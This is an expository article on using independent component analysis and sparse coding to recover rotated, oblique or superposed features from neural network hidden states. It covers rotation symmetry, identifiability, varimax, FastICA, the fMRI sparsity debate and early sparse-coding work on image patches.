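# Independent component analysis and sparse coding for finding rotated features in neural hidden states

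## Hidden states, axes and what a rotation changes

Independent component analysis (ICA) and sparse coding are two families of statistical methods for splitting vectors into simpler parts. ICA searches for linear coordinates that vary independently of one another. Sparse coding writes each vector as a combination of a few vectors from a fixed or learned list. Both predate modern deep learning, but researchers now apply them to a neural network's hidden states, the vectors it computes between input and output, hoping to recover the separate properties of the input that the network represents. A property need not correspond to a single number in the vector. A network might store "this word is a verb" and "this text is French" along two directions that each involve hundreds of numbers, in which case inspecting the numbers one at a time shows only mixtures. In the simplest version of the problem,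 the mixing is a rotation, and the task is to reverse it.

### The vectors inside a network

At each layer, a network computes a list of numbers for each input or, in a language model, for each token (a word or piece of a word). This list is the hidden state, or activation, written h below. A hidden state with d entries is a point in d-dimensional space, and each entry is a coordinate that gives the point's position along one axis. Researchers call the coordinates neurons when the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, researchers often study the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

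A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, though nobody has a fully satisfying definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which they admitted was slightly circular. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add a causal condition. A feature must predict the presence of a concept, and changing the feature must change the behaviour associated with that concept.

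The feature direction is the vector along which the network writes the feature. If the directions are f₁, f₂ and so on, and the strengths of the features on a given input are z₁, z₂ and so on, then

h = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …

This equation is an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces. The geometry below applies only where the equation holds.

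Features are axis-aligned if each lies along one coordinate axis. If they were, we could read each feature's strength from a single number and change it without changing the others, and the weights between two layers would show directly which features in one affect which features in the next. Elhage and colleagues imagine an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red, another for a left-facing curve, and another for a dog's snout. Some neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, a vision network, come close to this. Many neurons elsewhere are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and neurons that respond to only one feature seem to be rare in large language models.

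Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network does not naturally divide into neurons, attention heads or layers. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a transformer's multilayer perceptrons (the blocks that apply a nonlinearity to each coordinate separately) provide as sparse a feature basis as sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a sparse code for hidden states. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. So the neuron axes can be useful even if single neurons are often hard to label.

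### The freedom to rotate, and what ReLU does to it

A rotation here means multiplication by an orthogonal matrix Q, a square matrix whose transpose is its inverse. Rotations preserve lengths and angles. This definition also includes reflections.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, give the basic argument for a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. The first layer computes h = W₁x from the input x, and the second computes the output f(x) = W₂h. Now multiply the first layer's weights by Q, so that the hidden state becomes Qh, and multiply the second layer's weights by the inverse of Q on the other side:

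f(x) = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The two Qs cancel. Every coordinate of the hidden state has changed, in general, and the function has not changed at all.

For example, if h = (1, 1) and W₂ = (2, 0), the output is 2. Rotating the plane 45 degrees anticlockwise changes the hidden state to (0, 1.41) and the compensated weights to (1.41, 1.41), but the output is still 2. The first coordinate was active and is now zero, yet the two networks give the same output for every input. If the first coordinate of such a network tracked dog snouts, that would be an accident of the particular weights.

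This argument does not require Q to be a rotation. Elhage and colleagues make the same point with an arbitrary invertible matrix M, applied to word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words) and undone in the weights that follow. They say that such a space has no privileged basis, meaning no set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from other directions. According to *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026), rotations of a transformer's residual stream cancel in the same way, and the only obstruction is the normalisation before each layer. In practice, favoured axes still emerge in the residual stream. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), following earlier work, attributes them to the training algorithm Adam.

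An elementwise nonlinearity removes most of this freedom. ReLU, the usual example, sets negative coordinates to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so it maps the hidden state h = (−2, 1) to (0, 1). Rotating h by 45 degrees first gives (−2.12, −0.71). Both coordinates are now negative, so ReLU returns (0, 0), and no matrix in the next layer can turn that back into (0, 1).

A later matrix can undo some linear changes made to the coordinates before a ReLU. It can undo a reordering, because ReLU treats all coordinates alike, and it can undo multiplying a coordinate by a positive number c, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, proved that for ReLU these are the only invertible linear changes that a later matrix can undo on every input, and *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode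 symmetries* (2023) relies on a similar lemma. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, only reordering can be undone. With no nonlinearity, any invertible linear change can be undone.

Godfrey and colleagues also checked the algebra on a small image classifier. They transformed the values entering one layer's ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. Random reorderings with positive rescalings reduced accuracy significantly less than random rotations did. Brown and colleagues rotated and froze the layers of a similar classifier one after another, retraining the remaining layers each time. The error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random, untrained weights. Retraining could in principle have compensated for the rotation in some other way, so this is a stronger result than the algebra alone.

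A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a neuron stands for, but it does not guarantee a clean answer. As Elhage and colleagues stress, the features may still lie off the axes.

### Three arrangements in the plane

Suppose we know the feature directions and want to know when a change of coordinates can put them on the axes. Two dimensions are enough to see what can happen.

For example, two perpendicular features at 30 and 120 degrees from the horizontal axis have unit vectors f₁ = (0.87, 0.5) and f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87). If the first feature has strength 2 and the second has strength 3, the hidden state is (0.23, 3.60), and neither coordinate matches the strength of either feature. Rotating the plane 30 degrees clockwise changes the hidden state to (2, 3), so each coordinate is now the strength of one feature. The same rotation recovers the strengths of these two features for every input.

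Both coordinates in this example were polysemantic before the rotation, since each responded to both features, even though there were as many dimensions as features. Polysemantic neurons alone therefore do not show that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, as Barez and colleagues also caution.

If f₁ is at 0 degrees and f₂ is at 60 degrees, no rotation can place both on the axes, because the axes are 90 degrees apart and a rotation preserves angles. A general invertible linear map can. With f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.5, 0.87), the map that sends (a, b) to (a − 0.58b, 1.15b) takes f₁ to (1, 0) and f₂ to (0, 1). This map stretches and shears the plane, so it changes the distances between hidden states.

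Projecting the hidden state onto a feature's direction also gives a false reading when features are oblique. Here a state containing only f₂ has a projection of 0.5 onto f₁. The vector (1, −0.58) measures the first feature correctly, giving 1 on f₁ and 0 on f₂. The direction that reads a feature therefore differs from the direction that writes it. For this reason, *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) uses separate matrices for reading and writing components when applying ICA to language models.

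The final example has three features in a plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. An invertible linear map sends different lines to different lines, so it cannot align all three features with the plane's two axes. A map that flattens the plane onto a line can put all three on one axis, but only by merging them. Mapping the plane linearly into three dimensions cannot give each feature its own axis either, because the three unit vectors add up to zero, a linear map preserves that relation, and three perpendicular unit vectors do not add up to zero.

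This is superposition, in which a hidden state represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not all orthogonal. Only d directions can be exactly orthogonal in d dimensions, but the number that can be almost orthogonal grows exponentially with d, so large spaces have far more room for superposition than the plane does. Superposition causes interference, where one active feature looks like slight activity in others. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that use superposition despite this interference when features are rarely active. According to Barez and colleagues, it is still a hypothesis that large language models do the same.

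The inner products between feature directions distinguish the three arrangements in any number of dimensions. They are the entries of FᵀF, where F is the matrix whose columns are the unit-length feature directions.

| Arrangement | FᵀF | What puts the features on the axes | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | The identity matrix | A rotation | Principal component analysis if the variances differ; otherwise a rotation found by ICA |
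| Oblique but linearly independent | Invertible, with some nonzero entries off the diagonal | A general invertible linear map | ICA |
| More features than dimensions | Not invertible | No linear map | Sparse coding, dictionary learning, sparse autoencoders |

Principal component analysis (PCA) turns the axes towards the directions of greatest variance. Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023), in *σ-PCA*, explain its limits with shapes. If the data fill a tilted rectangle, PCA can find the tilt from the direction of the long side. If they fill a tilted square, the variances are equal and PCA cannot find the tilt, but ICA can use the corners to find it. If they fill a circular Gaussian cloud, the data look the same under every rotation.

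To find oblique features, ICA first whitens the data with a linear transformation that makes the coordinates uncorrelated with variance one, then searches for a rotation. In this standard form, it returns at most as many directions as the space has dimensions. Dimensionality reduction has the same limit, which Sharkey and colleagues cite as a key reason the field moved to sparse dictionary learning.

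Sparsity helps select one code when several describe the same hidden state. In the example with three features, adding the same number to all three strengths leaves the hidden state unchanged, so the codes (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) describe the same point. A method that prefers fewer active features picks the first. But if the first two features are both active at strength 1, the hidden state equals −f₃, and a method that allows negative strengths will wrongly pick f₃ alone.

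In practice, the researcher knows neither F nor the number of features, so choosing a method means guessing which arrangement the network uses.

### How far the data determine the features

Even if a suitable map exists, it may be impossible to find from hidden states alone. Whether it can be found is a question of identifiability. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition. Let z be the list of true feature strengths. A method identifies the features up to a class of transformations if its output always equals some fixed transformation from that class, applied to z. The smaller the class, the more the method has determined, so identifiability results can be roughly ranked by the size of the class.

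Identification up to permutation and scale ranks highest. The method returns every feature on its own coordinate, perhaps in a different order, in different units or with a flipped sign. Joshi and colleagues use the example of an electrical circuit with temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. An output of (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) still has one quantity per coordinate and loses little of interest. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022) calls recovery up to permutation the gold standard. For an overcomplete dictionary, the equivalent is recovering the atoms (the vectors in the dictionary) correctly except for their order and scale.

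Identification up to rotation is much weaker than it sounds. The method returns Qz, which preserves lengths, angles and distances, but the individual coordinates may be meaningless. Elhage and colleagues remark that cat and car seem to be features, whereas "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures. Rotating the cat and car axes by 45 degrees produces these mixtures, up to scale. Kanavati and colleagues call rotation the worst of the four usual ambiguities (the others are scale, sign and order) and say it is why representations fail to reproduce from one run to the next.

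A method may identify the features even less precisely, only up to an invertible linear map. Angles and relative lengths are then lost too, but a linear readout can still extract the same information because it can absorb the inverse of the map. Roeder and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that a large family of discriminative models, which learn to predict a target from an input, determine their representations up to such a map. The same is true of the two-layer linear network if we know only its function, since applying any invertible M after the first layer and undoing it in the second leaves that function unchanged.

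At the bottom of the ladder, the features are not identifiable, so two solutions can fit equally well without any simple map between them. The ladder leaves out some cases, such as methods that recover each feature on its own coordinate but distort its scale nonlinearly.

The metric must match the level of identification that a researcher claims. Researchers usually check linear identification by training a linear readout to predict the true features and reporting the share of variance it explains. The readout can score perfectly whether each coordinate holds one feature or a mixture of all of them. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is stricter because it pairs each true feature with one learned coordinate. But Joshi and colleagues found that when the true features were strongly correlated, encoders that still mixed them had an MCC as high as 0.97.

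## How independent component analysis fixes the rotation, 1931 to 2013

Psychologists ran into the rotation problem in the 1930s, when Louis Leon Thurstone developed multiple factor analysis, which explains a large table of test results by a few underlying factors. If a class of students sits an exam with many questions, principal component analysis can summarise each student's results in two numbers, but each number will probably mix verbal ability with mathematical ability. Rotating the two axes that define these numbers changes the numbers but not how well they approximate the results, and at some angle one axis may line up with verbal ability and the other with mathematical ability. Psychologists and statisticians argued for decades about whether anything in the data could justify choosing that angle.

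### Simple structure and varimax

Thurstone wanted the rotation that leaves the most zeros in the table of factors, a condition he called simple structure. He searched for it by hand, plotting the factors in pairs and hoping to see radial streaks, with most points near the origin and nearly all the rest along two lines through it. He trusted the result if he could turn the axes to run along the streaks, but no placement of the axes convinced him if the points filled a disc evenly. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, quote his surprise in 1947 that "so simple and plausible an idea should meet with a storm of protest".

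In 1958 Henry Kaiser replaced Thurstone's eye with a formula, the varimax criterion. Take a table U whose columns are perpendicular and of unit length, as PCA produces. Varimax searches for the rotation R that maximises

v(R) = Σ over columns of [ average of y⁴ − (average of y²)² ]

where y runs over the entries of one column of UR. The bracket is the variance of the squared entries. It is large when a column has a few big entries and many near zero, so the formula rewards roughly what Thurstone was looking for. A rotation keeps every column at unit length, which makes the subtracted term a constant, and so varimax simply maximises the sum of the fourth powers.

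The protesters had a good argument that data cannot determine the rotation. Suppose the scores follow x = Λz + noise, where z holds independent Gaussian factors of variance one and Λ holds the weights that connect factors to questions. The factors contribute ΛΛᵀ to the covariance of the scores. Replacing Λ with ΛQ, for any rotation Q, leaves this contribution unchanged, because ΛQQᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ. The mean and covariance of a Gaussian determine its whole distribution, so no amount of data can distinguish one rotation from another. Anderson and Rubin set this out formally in 1956. Textbooks still repeat the argument, usually adding that rotation makes factors easier to interpret. It is hard to see why it would if the rotation is arbitrary.

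Rohe and Zeng resolved the puzzle by questioning the Gaussian assumption. James Clerk Maxwell had shown in 1860 that the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables that stays the same under every rotation. Independent factors with any other distribution therefore leave some trace of their axes in the data. Rohe and Zeng proved that if the factors are independent, have variance one and are leptokurtic (heavier-tailed than a Gaussian), then with unlimited data the rotation that maximises the varimax criterion recovers them, except for their order and signs. They also proved a version of this result for large, noisy tables in which most entries are zero.

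Any variable that equals zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, is leptokurtic if its fourth moment exists. So when Thurstone checked for zeros, he was checking one of the conditions that make the rotation recoverable, though he did not think of it that way. Zeros do not guarantee the other condition, independence, because the factors of a very sparse table can still rise and fall together.

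As a demonstration, Rohe and Zeng took 300,000 *New York Times* articles and recorded which of 102,660 words each one contained. The leading principal components showed Thurstone's streaks at an angle to the axes, and varimax rotated the streaks to line up with them. It is less clear how far the result holds when there are many factors with only slightly heavy tails. Han (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, derived conditions on the sample size, the number of factors and the kurtosis under which varimax works or fails, but left the exact requirement for success open.

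### The ICA model and whitening

Researchers in signal processing reached much the same mathematics from a different problem. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce it with two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on the distances. Nobody knows the weights, and the task is to recover the voices from the recordings. In matrix form,

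x = As

where x holds the recordings, s the sources and A the unknown mixing matrix. This is the linear equation for hidden states with new letters: the columns of A are the feature directions and the entries of s are the feature strengths. ICA adds the assumption that the sources are statistically independent, so that knowing one of them gives no information about the others.

The scale, sign and order of the sources are arbitrary here too, and by convention each source has variance one.

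Whitening removes about half of the unknowns in A. If the covariance matrix of x (after subtracting the mean) has eigenvectors E and eigenvalues D, the whitened data are

x̃ = E D^(−1/2) Eᵀ x

Whitening shrinks the directions in which the data vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little, until the covariance is the identity matrix. The whitened data are still a linear mixture of the same sources, x̃ = Ãs. Since the sources are uncorrelated and have variance one, the covariance of x̃ is ÃÃᵀ, which must equal the identity. The new mixing matrix Ã is therefore orthogonal, so finding it only requires finding a rotation.

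If the two oblique features from the previous section, at 0 and 60 degrees, have independent strengths with variance one, the data spread most along the 30-degree line between them, with variance 1.5, and least at right angles to it, with variance 0.5. Whitening squeezes the plane along that line and stretches it in the perpendicular direction, which moves the features to −15 and 75 degrees, at right angles to each other. This leaves one angle to find instead of the four unknown entries of A. In 768 dimensions, the hidden-state width of the smallest GPT-2 language model, whitening cuts the unknowns from 589,824 to 294,528.

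Correlations can't identify the right rotation of whitened data, because every rotation of it is also white. Hyvärinen and Oja use four equally likely points, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), to show that uncorrelated coordinates can still depend on each other. Whenever one coordinate is nonzero, the other must be zero. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate is 0.71 or −0.71, and knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other, although the covariance is the same as before.

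### Why independence is enough

Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defined ICA as the search for the linear transformation that makes the components as independent as possible, and proved the theorem on which the method rests. Suppose that A is invertible, the sources are independent, and at most one of them is Gaussian. If an invertible matrix B makes the outputs y = Bx independent, then each output is one of the original sources multiplied by a constant. The sources are therefore identifiable up to permutation and scale.

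Theis (2004) notes in *Uniqueness of real and complex linear independent component analysis revisited* that the proof relies on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. By this theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian.

Each output is a weighted sum of the sources. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, a non-Gaussian source can enter only one output. If one source is Gaussian, the theorem would allow it to enter two, but those outputs would share no other source and so would be correlated, which contradicts their independence. Every source therefore enters exactly one output. Since the map is invertible and there are as many outputs as sources, every output contains exactly one source.

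Theis gives a more direct proof, which also explains why Gaussian sources are a problem. If coordinates are independent, their joint log density is a sum of functions of one variable each, so its mixed second derivatives are all zero. A rotation that mixes non-Gaussian sources makes some of these derivatives nonzero somewhere, so the rotation is detectable. For a whitened Gaussian, the matrix of second derivatives is minus the identity at every point, so a rotation doesn't change it and can't be detected.

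When two or more sources are Gaussian, ICA can still find the non-Gaussian ones. Hyvärinen and Oja point this out when they compare ICA with projection pursuit, an older method of searching for "interesting" directions in data. Only the rotation among the Gaussian sources stays undetermined.

Comon's theorem assumes exact independence and complete knowledge of the distribution. It offers no guarantee when the sources are only nearly independent or the sample is small.

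### Finding the sources by their kurtosis

In practice, ICA looks for the directions along which the data are least Gaussian, because these tend to isolate single sources. By the central limit theorem, sums of independent variables tend towards a Gaussian, so a direction that mixes several sources is usually more Gaussian than the sources themselves.

The simplest measure is excess kurtosis. For a variable y with mean zero and variance one it is

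kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3

where the average runs over samples. For hidden states this means following one direction across many inputs, as opposed to comparing the coordinates on a single input. A Gaussian scores zero. Leptokurtic variables, which are often near zero and occasionally large, score above zero. Flat distributions score below zero.

Two rules make the measure easy to work with. If we leave the variance unscaled and define kurtosis as E[y⁴] − 3(E[y²])², the kurtosis of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their kurtoses, and multiplying a variable by a multiplies its kurtosis by a⁴. Take two independent sources with the same excess kurtosis K. In the whitened plane, the direction at angle t from the first source reads y = s₁ cos t + s₂ sin t, which has variance one, so

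kurt(y) = K (cos⁴ t + sin⁴ t)

The kurtosis is K along either axis and K/2 at 45 degrees, which is its lowest value if K is positive. In that case, someone who could measure only the kurtosis in each direction would find the sources by turning toward higher kurtosis.

Sparse features have very high excess kurtosis. Suppose a feature is zero on 95% of inputs and has a Gaussian strength with mean zero and variance σ² on the other 5%. Its second moment is 0.05σ² and its fourth moment is 0.05 × 3σ⁴. Dividing the fourth moment by the square of the second gives 3/0.05 = 60, and subtracting 3 gives an excess kurtosis of 57. Rotating the direction 15 degrees from this feature towards another like it lowers the excess kurtosis to about 50. It falls to 36 at 30 degrees and to 28.5 halfway between the two features.

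In high dimensions the signal is much harder to find by chance. Suppose 768 independent features of this kind fill a 768-dimensional space. A direction with weights w₁, w₂ and so on has kurtosis 57 × (w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ + …). For a random direction in n dimensions, the sum of the fourth powers averages 3/(n + 2), so the expected kurtosis is 57 × 3/770, or about 0.22. A histogram of that projection would look Gaussian to almost anyone, even though every feature is strongly non-Gaussian. Sampling directions at random therefore won't find the features in practice, so ICA needs an optimiser.

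Varimax is close to ICA. By the kurtosis formula, the sum of fourth powers that varimax maximises on centred and whitened data equals the sum of the kurtoses plus a constant. However, varimax maximises the signed sum, while ICA methods based on kurtosis usually maximise its absolute value, which works for flat sources as well as spiky ones. Two uniform sources, each with K = −1.2, fill a square, and the signed sum is highest at 45 degrees, so varimax would rotate the axes to the square's diagonals, as far as possible from the correct directions.

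### FastICA and infomax

Hyvärinen and Oja describe a widely used algorithm for the search, FastICA, which Liu and Han adapted for language models in 2026. It has five steps:

1. Centre the data by subtracting the mean.
2. Whiten the data, and drop directions of very small variance if need be.
3. Start from a random unit vector w. Replace it with E[x g(wᵀx)] − E[g′(wᵀx)] w, where the averages run over samples of whitened data, and rescale the result to length one.
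4. To find several sources, keep their vectors perpendicular. One option is to find them one at a time and subtract from each new vector its projections onto the earlier ones. The other is to update all of them together, as the rows of a matrix W, and replace W with (WWᵀ)^(−1/2) W, which treats them all equally.
5. Stop when the old and new vectors point along the same line. Otherwise repeat the update.

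The function g sets the measure of non-Gaussianity, and choosing g(u) = u³ gives kurtosis. If w is described by its weights on the true sources, and those sources are independent with equal kurtosis K, the update turns each weight c into Kc³. The algorithm is fast in this case because cubing shrinks small weights far more than large ones. A vector that starts 30 degrees from one of two sources is 10.9 degrees away after one update, 0.4 degrees after two, and about 0.00002 degrees after three. With real data, the averages can only be estimated, so the final accuracy depends on the sample.

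A few extreme samples can dominate kurtosis because it depends on fourth powers. Hyvärinen and Oja therefore recommend functions that grow more slowly, such as g(u) = tanh(u). They use these to approximate negentropy, the difference between the entropy of a Gaussian and that of a variable with the same variance. The Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given variance, so negentropy is zero only for a Gaussian. For uncorrelated outputs of variance one, maximising the total negentropy is the same as minimising mutual information, the standard measure of dependence. This justifies the search for non-Gaussian directions more rigorously than the argument from the central limit theorem.

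Infomax, which Bell and Sejnowski introduced in 1995, starts from a neural network instead. It passes each output through an S-shaped function and adjusts the weights to maximise the entropy of the results. Later work showed that this is equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation. If fᵢ is the assumed density of source i and wᵢ is the i-th row of W, the log likelihood of T samples is

L = Σₜ Σᵢ log fᵢ(wᵢᵀxₜ) + T log |det W|

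and infomax maximises this when the slope of each S-shaped function equals fᵢ. The assumed densities can be crude. It is enough, according to Hyvärinen and Oja, to get right whether each source is heavier-tailed or flatter than a Gaussian. If that guess is wrong, the estimates can be completely wrong.

### Where the assumptions break

This form of ICA assumes that the data are a fixed linear mixture of independent sources, with at most one Gaussian source, no more sources than dimensions, negligible noise and many samples. Hidden states could violate any of these assumptions. Nonlinear mixtures need a different theory, which is covered in the later discussion of what training determines.

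Language violates the independence assumption most obviously when one feature implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". Suppose "animal" is active with strength one on 10% of tokens, and "dog" on 2%, always together with "animal". The correlation between them is 0.43. ICA returns uncorrelated components, so it cannot return both features as they are. If it keeps "dog" intact, the only combination of the two that is uncorrelated with it is "animal" minus 0.92 times "dog". Apart from scale and a constant shift, that component equals 1 on cats and horses and 0.08 on dogs, so a researcher would label it "animals other than dogs". The direction that ICA assigns to "dog" then includes most of the "animal" direction as well. Because both components are sparse and easy to name, the researcher would see no sign in the output that the general "animal" feature is missing.

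Noise interferes with whitening. Hyvärinen and Oja leave it out of the basic model, reasoning that the noise-free model is hard enough to estimate and seems to suffice for many applications. In the earlier example with features at 0 and 60 degrees, adding Gaussian noise of variance 0.5 in every direction raises the variances along and across the 30-degree line from 1.5 and 0.5 to 2 and 1. Whitening then opens the angle between the features to only 78 degrees, so no rotation can put both on the axes. Perpendicular features stay perpendicular after whitening if the noise is uniform, but their excess kurtosis still falls. Noise with the same variance as a feature doubles the variance along its direction and cuts the excess kurtosis to a quarter.

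Standard ICA has at most one output per dimension, so it cannot recover every source when there are more sources than dimensions, as in superposition. Overcomplete versions of ICA address this case, which sparse coding also addresses.

With too few samples, ICA can find features that do not exist. For example, if we whiten 10,000 samples of pure Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions, a typical sample lies about √768, or 27.7, from the origin. If w points straight at one such sample, the projection is about 27.7 for that sample and has ordinary Gaussian values for the rest. That sample alone adds 768²/10,000, or about 59, to the measured kurtosis, while a real feature active on 5% of inputs has a kurtosis of 57. An optimiser that searches for high-kurtosis directions can easily settle on one of these false features, and there are as many of them as there are samples. With a million samples, a single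 sample adds only 0.6. As a rough guide, a kurtosis search needs many more samples than the square of the number of dimensions.

Reducing the dimension first helps a great deal. In 50 dimensions, 10,000 samples leave a spurious kurtosis of about 0.25. Hyvärinen and Oja recommend this partly because it prevents what they call overlearning, but it may also discard features with small variance. Checking how many samples drive a component is also useful. In the newspaper data, Rohe and Zeng removed 12 of the 50 leading principal components because a few articles dominated them.

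### Independence or sparsity?

Brain imaging researchers have disputed what ICA detects. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in small volumes of the brain, called voxels. Neuroscientists use ICA to split the recordings into spatial maps, each with its own time course, and often treat the voxels as the samples. There is no physical reason for these maps to be independent, yet the method works. In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) argued that infomax and FastICA succeed because the maps are sparse.

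Part of the evidence from Daubechies and colleagues was a simulation with two artificial maps on a 100-by-100 grid. Each map had an active rectangle against a noisy background, and the algorithms received two mixtures of the maps. Moving one rectangle changed the overlap, and the maps were exactly independent at one amount of overlap. With rectangles that covered 15% and 20% of the grid, both algorithms failed to separate independent maps in one version of the test, but succeeded when the rectangles were moved apart, which made the maps dependent. With rectangles that covered 4% and 5%, both algorithms succeeded at every overlap.

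They then looked for the same pattern in three human subjects, who watched two flashing wedges, each spanning 120 degrees of a disc. The wedges are independent over the disc when they overlap by 40 degrees, because each wedge then covers a third of the disc and a third of the other wedge. The independent arrangement gave no clear advantage. Results usually improved when the analysis was widened from the brain area that responded to the disc to the whole brain, which made the active regions a smaller share of the total.

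Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* that resizing the rectangles changes more than sparsity. In ICA the source is the whole map, so its distribution combines the values in the rectangle with those in the background. For the medium and large rectangles, this combined distribution had two peaks and an excess kurtosis near zero. The kurtosis version of FastICA relies on excess kurtosis to find sources, so it had almost no signal to use. The infomax setting assumed heavy-tailed sources, which these were not.

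To isolate this effect, Calhoun and colleagues drew strictly independent sources with the same distributions, mixed them with random matrices and ran four algorithms. They added a case where the rectangles fill most of the map, making the sources hardly sparse by the definition Daubechies and colleagues used in the simulation. They also included ICA-EBM, an algorithm that adapts to the sources' distributions. In the scores below, zero means perfect separation, and Calhoun and colleagues count anything under 0.1 as good.

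| Rectangles | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | Infomax, heavy-tailed setting | Infomax, flat setting | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

FastICA and the usual infomax did best on the least sparse maps, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that sparsity drives their performance. The adaptive algorithm separated the sources every time, so the other two failed because their settings didn't match the data.

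This account of the failures is convincing, but it does not explain all of the original evidence. Every source in the rerun was independent, so the rerun cannot explain why the algorithms also separated dependent maps, and Calhoun and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with the wedges. They also acknowledge that sparsity depends on which value counts as zero. If zero is set to the typical value inside the rectangle, a very large rectangle is sparse too, because only a few pixels differ much from that value.

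The four points from earlier show that both sides can be right, depending on the ICA settings. When the points lie on the axes, their coordinates are sparse and dependent, and each has an excess kurtosis of −1. Rotating the points by 45 degrees makes the coordinates dense and independent, each with an excess kurtosis of −2. FastICA with kurtosis maximizes the absolute value, so it picks the independent coordinates. Infomax with its usual heavy-tailed density assigns a higher likelihood to the sparse ones. Sparse and sensible components from running ICA on hidden states are therefore not evidence that the network's features are independent.

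## Sparse coding and the recovery of more features than dimensions, 1996 to 2015

Sparse coding, which can find more features than a hidden state has dimensions, began as a theory of vision. Neuroscientists wanted to know why simple cells, neurons in the mammalian primary visual cortex, each respond to small patterns of light and dark at one position, angle and scale.

### Learning atoms from photographs

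In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested the idea that such cells describe each scene with a few elements from a large stock. They wrote a small patch of an image, x, as approximately Dz. The columns of D are the atoms of the dictionary, and the entries of z are the code. They then searched for the dictionary and the codes that minimise, on average over many patches,

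E = |x − Dz|² + λ [S(z₁) + S(z₂) + …]

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, and λ weights sparsity against accuracy. For S they tried log(1 + z²), |z| and −exp(−z²), with similar results. Among codes of the same Euclidean length, all three give a lower penalty to those that concentrate their activity in fewer coefficients. With the logarithm, for example, the penalty is 1.39 for the code (1, 1) but 1.10 for (1.41, 0).

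Learning alternates between two steps. In the first, the dictionary stays fixed and each patch gets its best code. Gradient descent on E changes coefficient i at a rate proportional to

dᵢᵀx − Σⱼ (dᵢᵀdⱼ) zⱼ − (λ/2) S′(zᵢ)

where dᵢ is atom i. The first term raises the coefficient if the patch resembles the atom. The second lowers it if other active atoms already account for that resemblance, using the same table of inner products that distinguished the three arrangements of features in the plane. The third pulls it towards zero.

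In the second step, the codes stay fixed and each atom moves a little in the direction of the average of zᵢ(x − Dz), which is the reconstruction error on the patches where that atom was active, weighted by its coefficient. The atoms' lengths also need a limit. Otherwise the algorithm could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by doubling an atom and halving its coefficient.

The resulting code is not a linear function of the input. For example, two atoms might lie at 0 and 60 degrees, with an input equal to the second atom. Projecting this input onto the first atom gives a false reading of 0.5, as the first section explained. With S(z) = |z| and λ = 0.2, the best code is (0, 0.9), which removes the false reading but also shrinks the correct coefficient by 10% because of the penalty. Olshausen and Field emphasised this nonlinearity in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis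 set* (1997), which deals with dictionaries that have more atoms than the input has dimensions. They suggested that it might explain why simple cells deviate slightly from linear behaviour.

In their 1996 experiment, Olshausen and Field took patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest and filtered them to even out the variance across spatial frequencies. They then trained 192 randomly initialized atoms on about 400,000 patches. Nearly all the atoms became short edges or bars, each with its own position, angle and scale, much like the patterns that simple cells respond to most strongly. Principal components of natural image patches, by contrast, spread across the whole patch. In tests on artificial images, the algorithm also recovered the atoms that had generated the images, including non-orthogonal ones.

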